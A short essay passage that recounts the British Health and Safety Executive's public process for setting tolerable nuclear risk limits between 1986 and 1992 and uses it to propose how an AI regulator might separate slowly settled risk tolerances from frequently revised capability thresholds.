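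Britain sought public input on its limits for nuclear risk. In 1986 Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the planned Sizewell B power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public and Parliament could respond. HSE did so in 1988, invited comments and published them all. A second public inquiry then examined the document, and HSE revised it in 1992. HSE wrote that the final judgement belonged to "the people who have to bear the risks". It also distinguished accepting a risk as it is from tolerating it, which means living with it for some benefit while trying to reduce it.

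That process took six years, roughly the time between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Anthropic's Fable 5. A regulator could still take years to settle how many deaths people will tolerate, because that number does not change with every model, and use a faster procedure for the capability thresholds, which need frequent revision.
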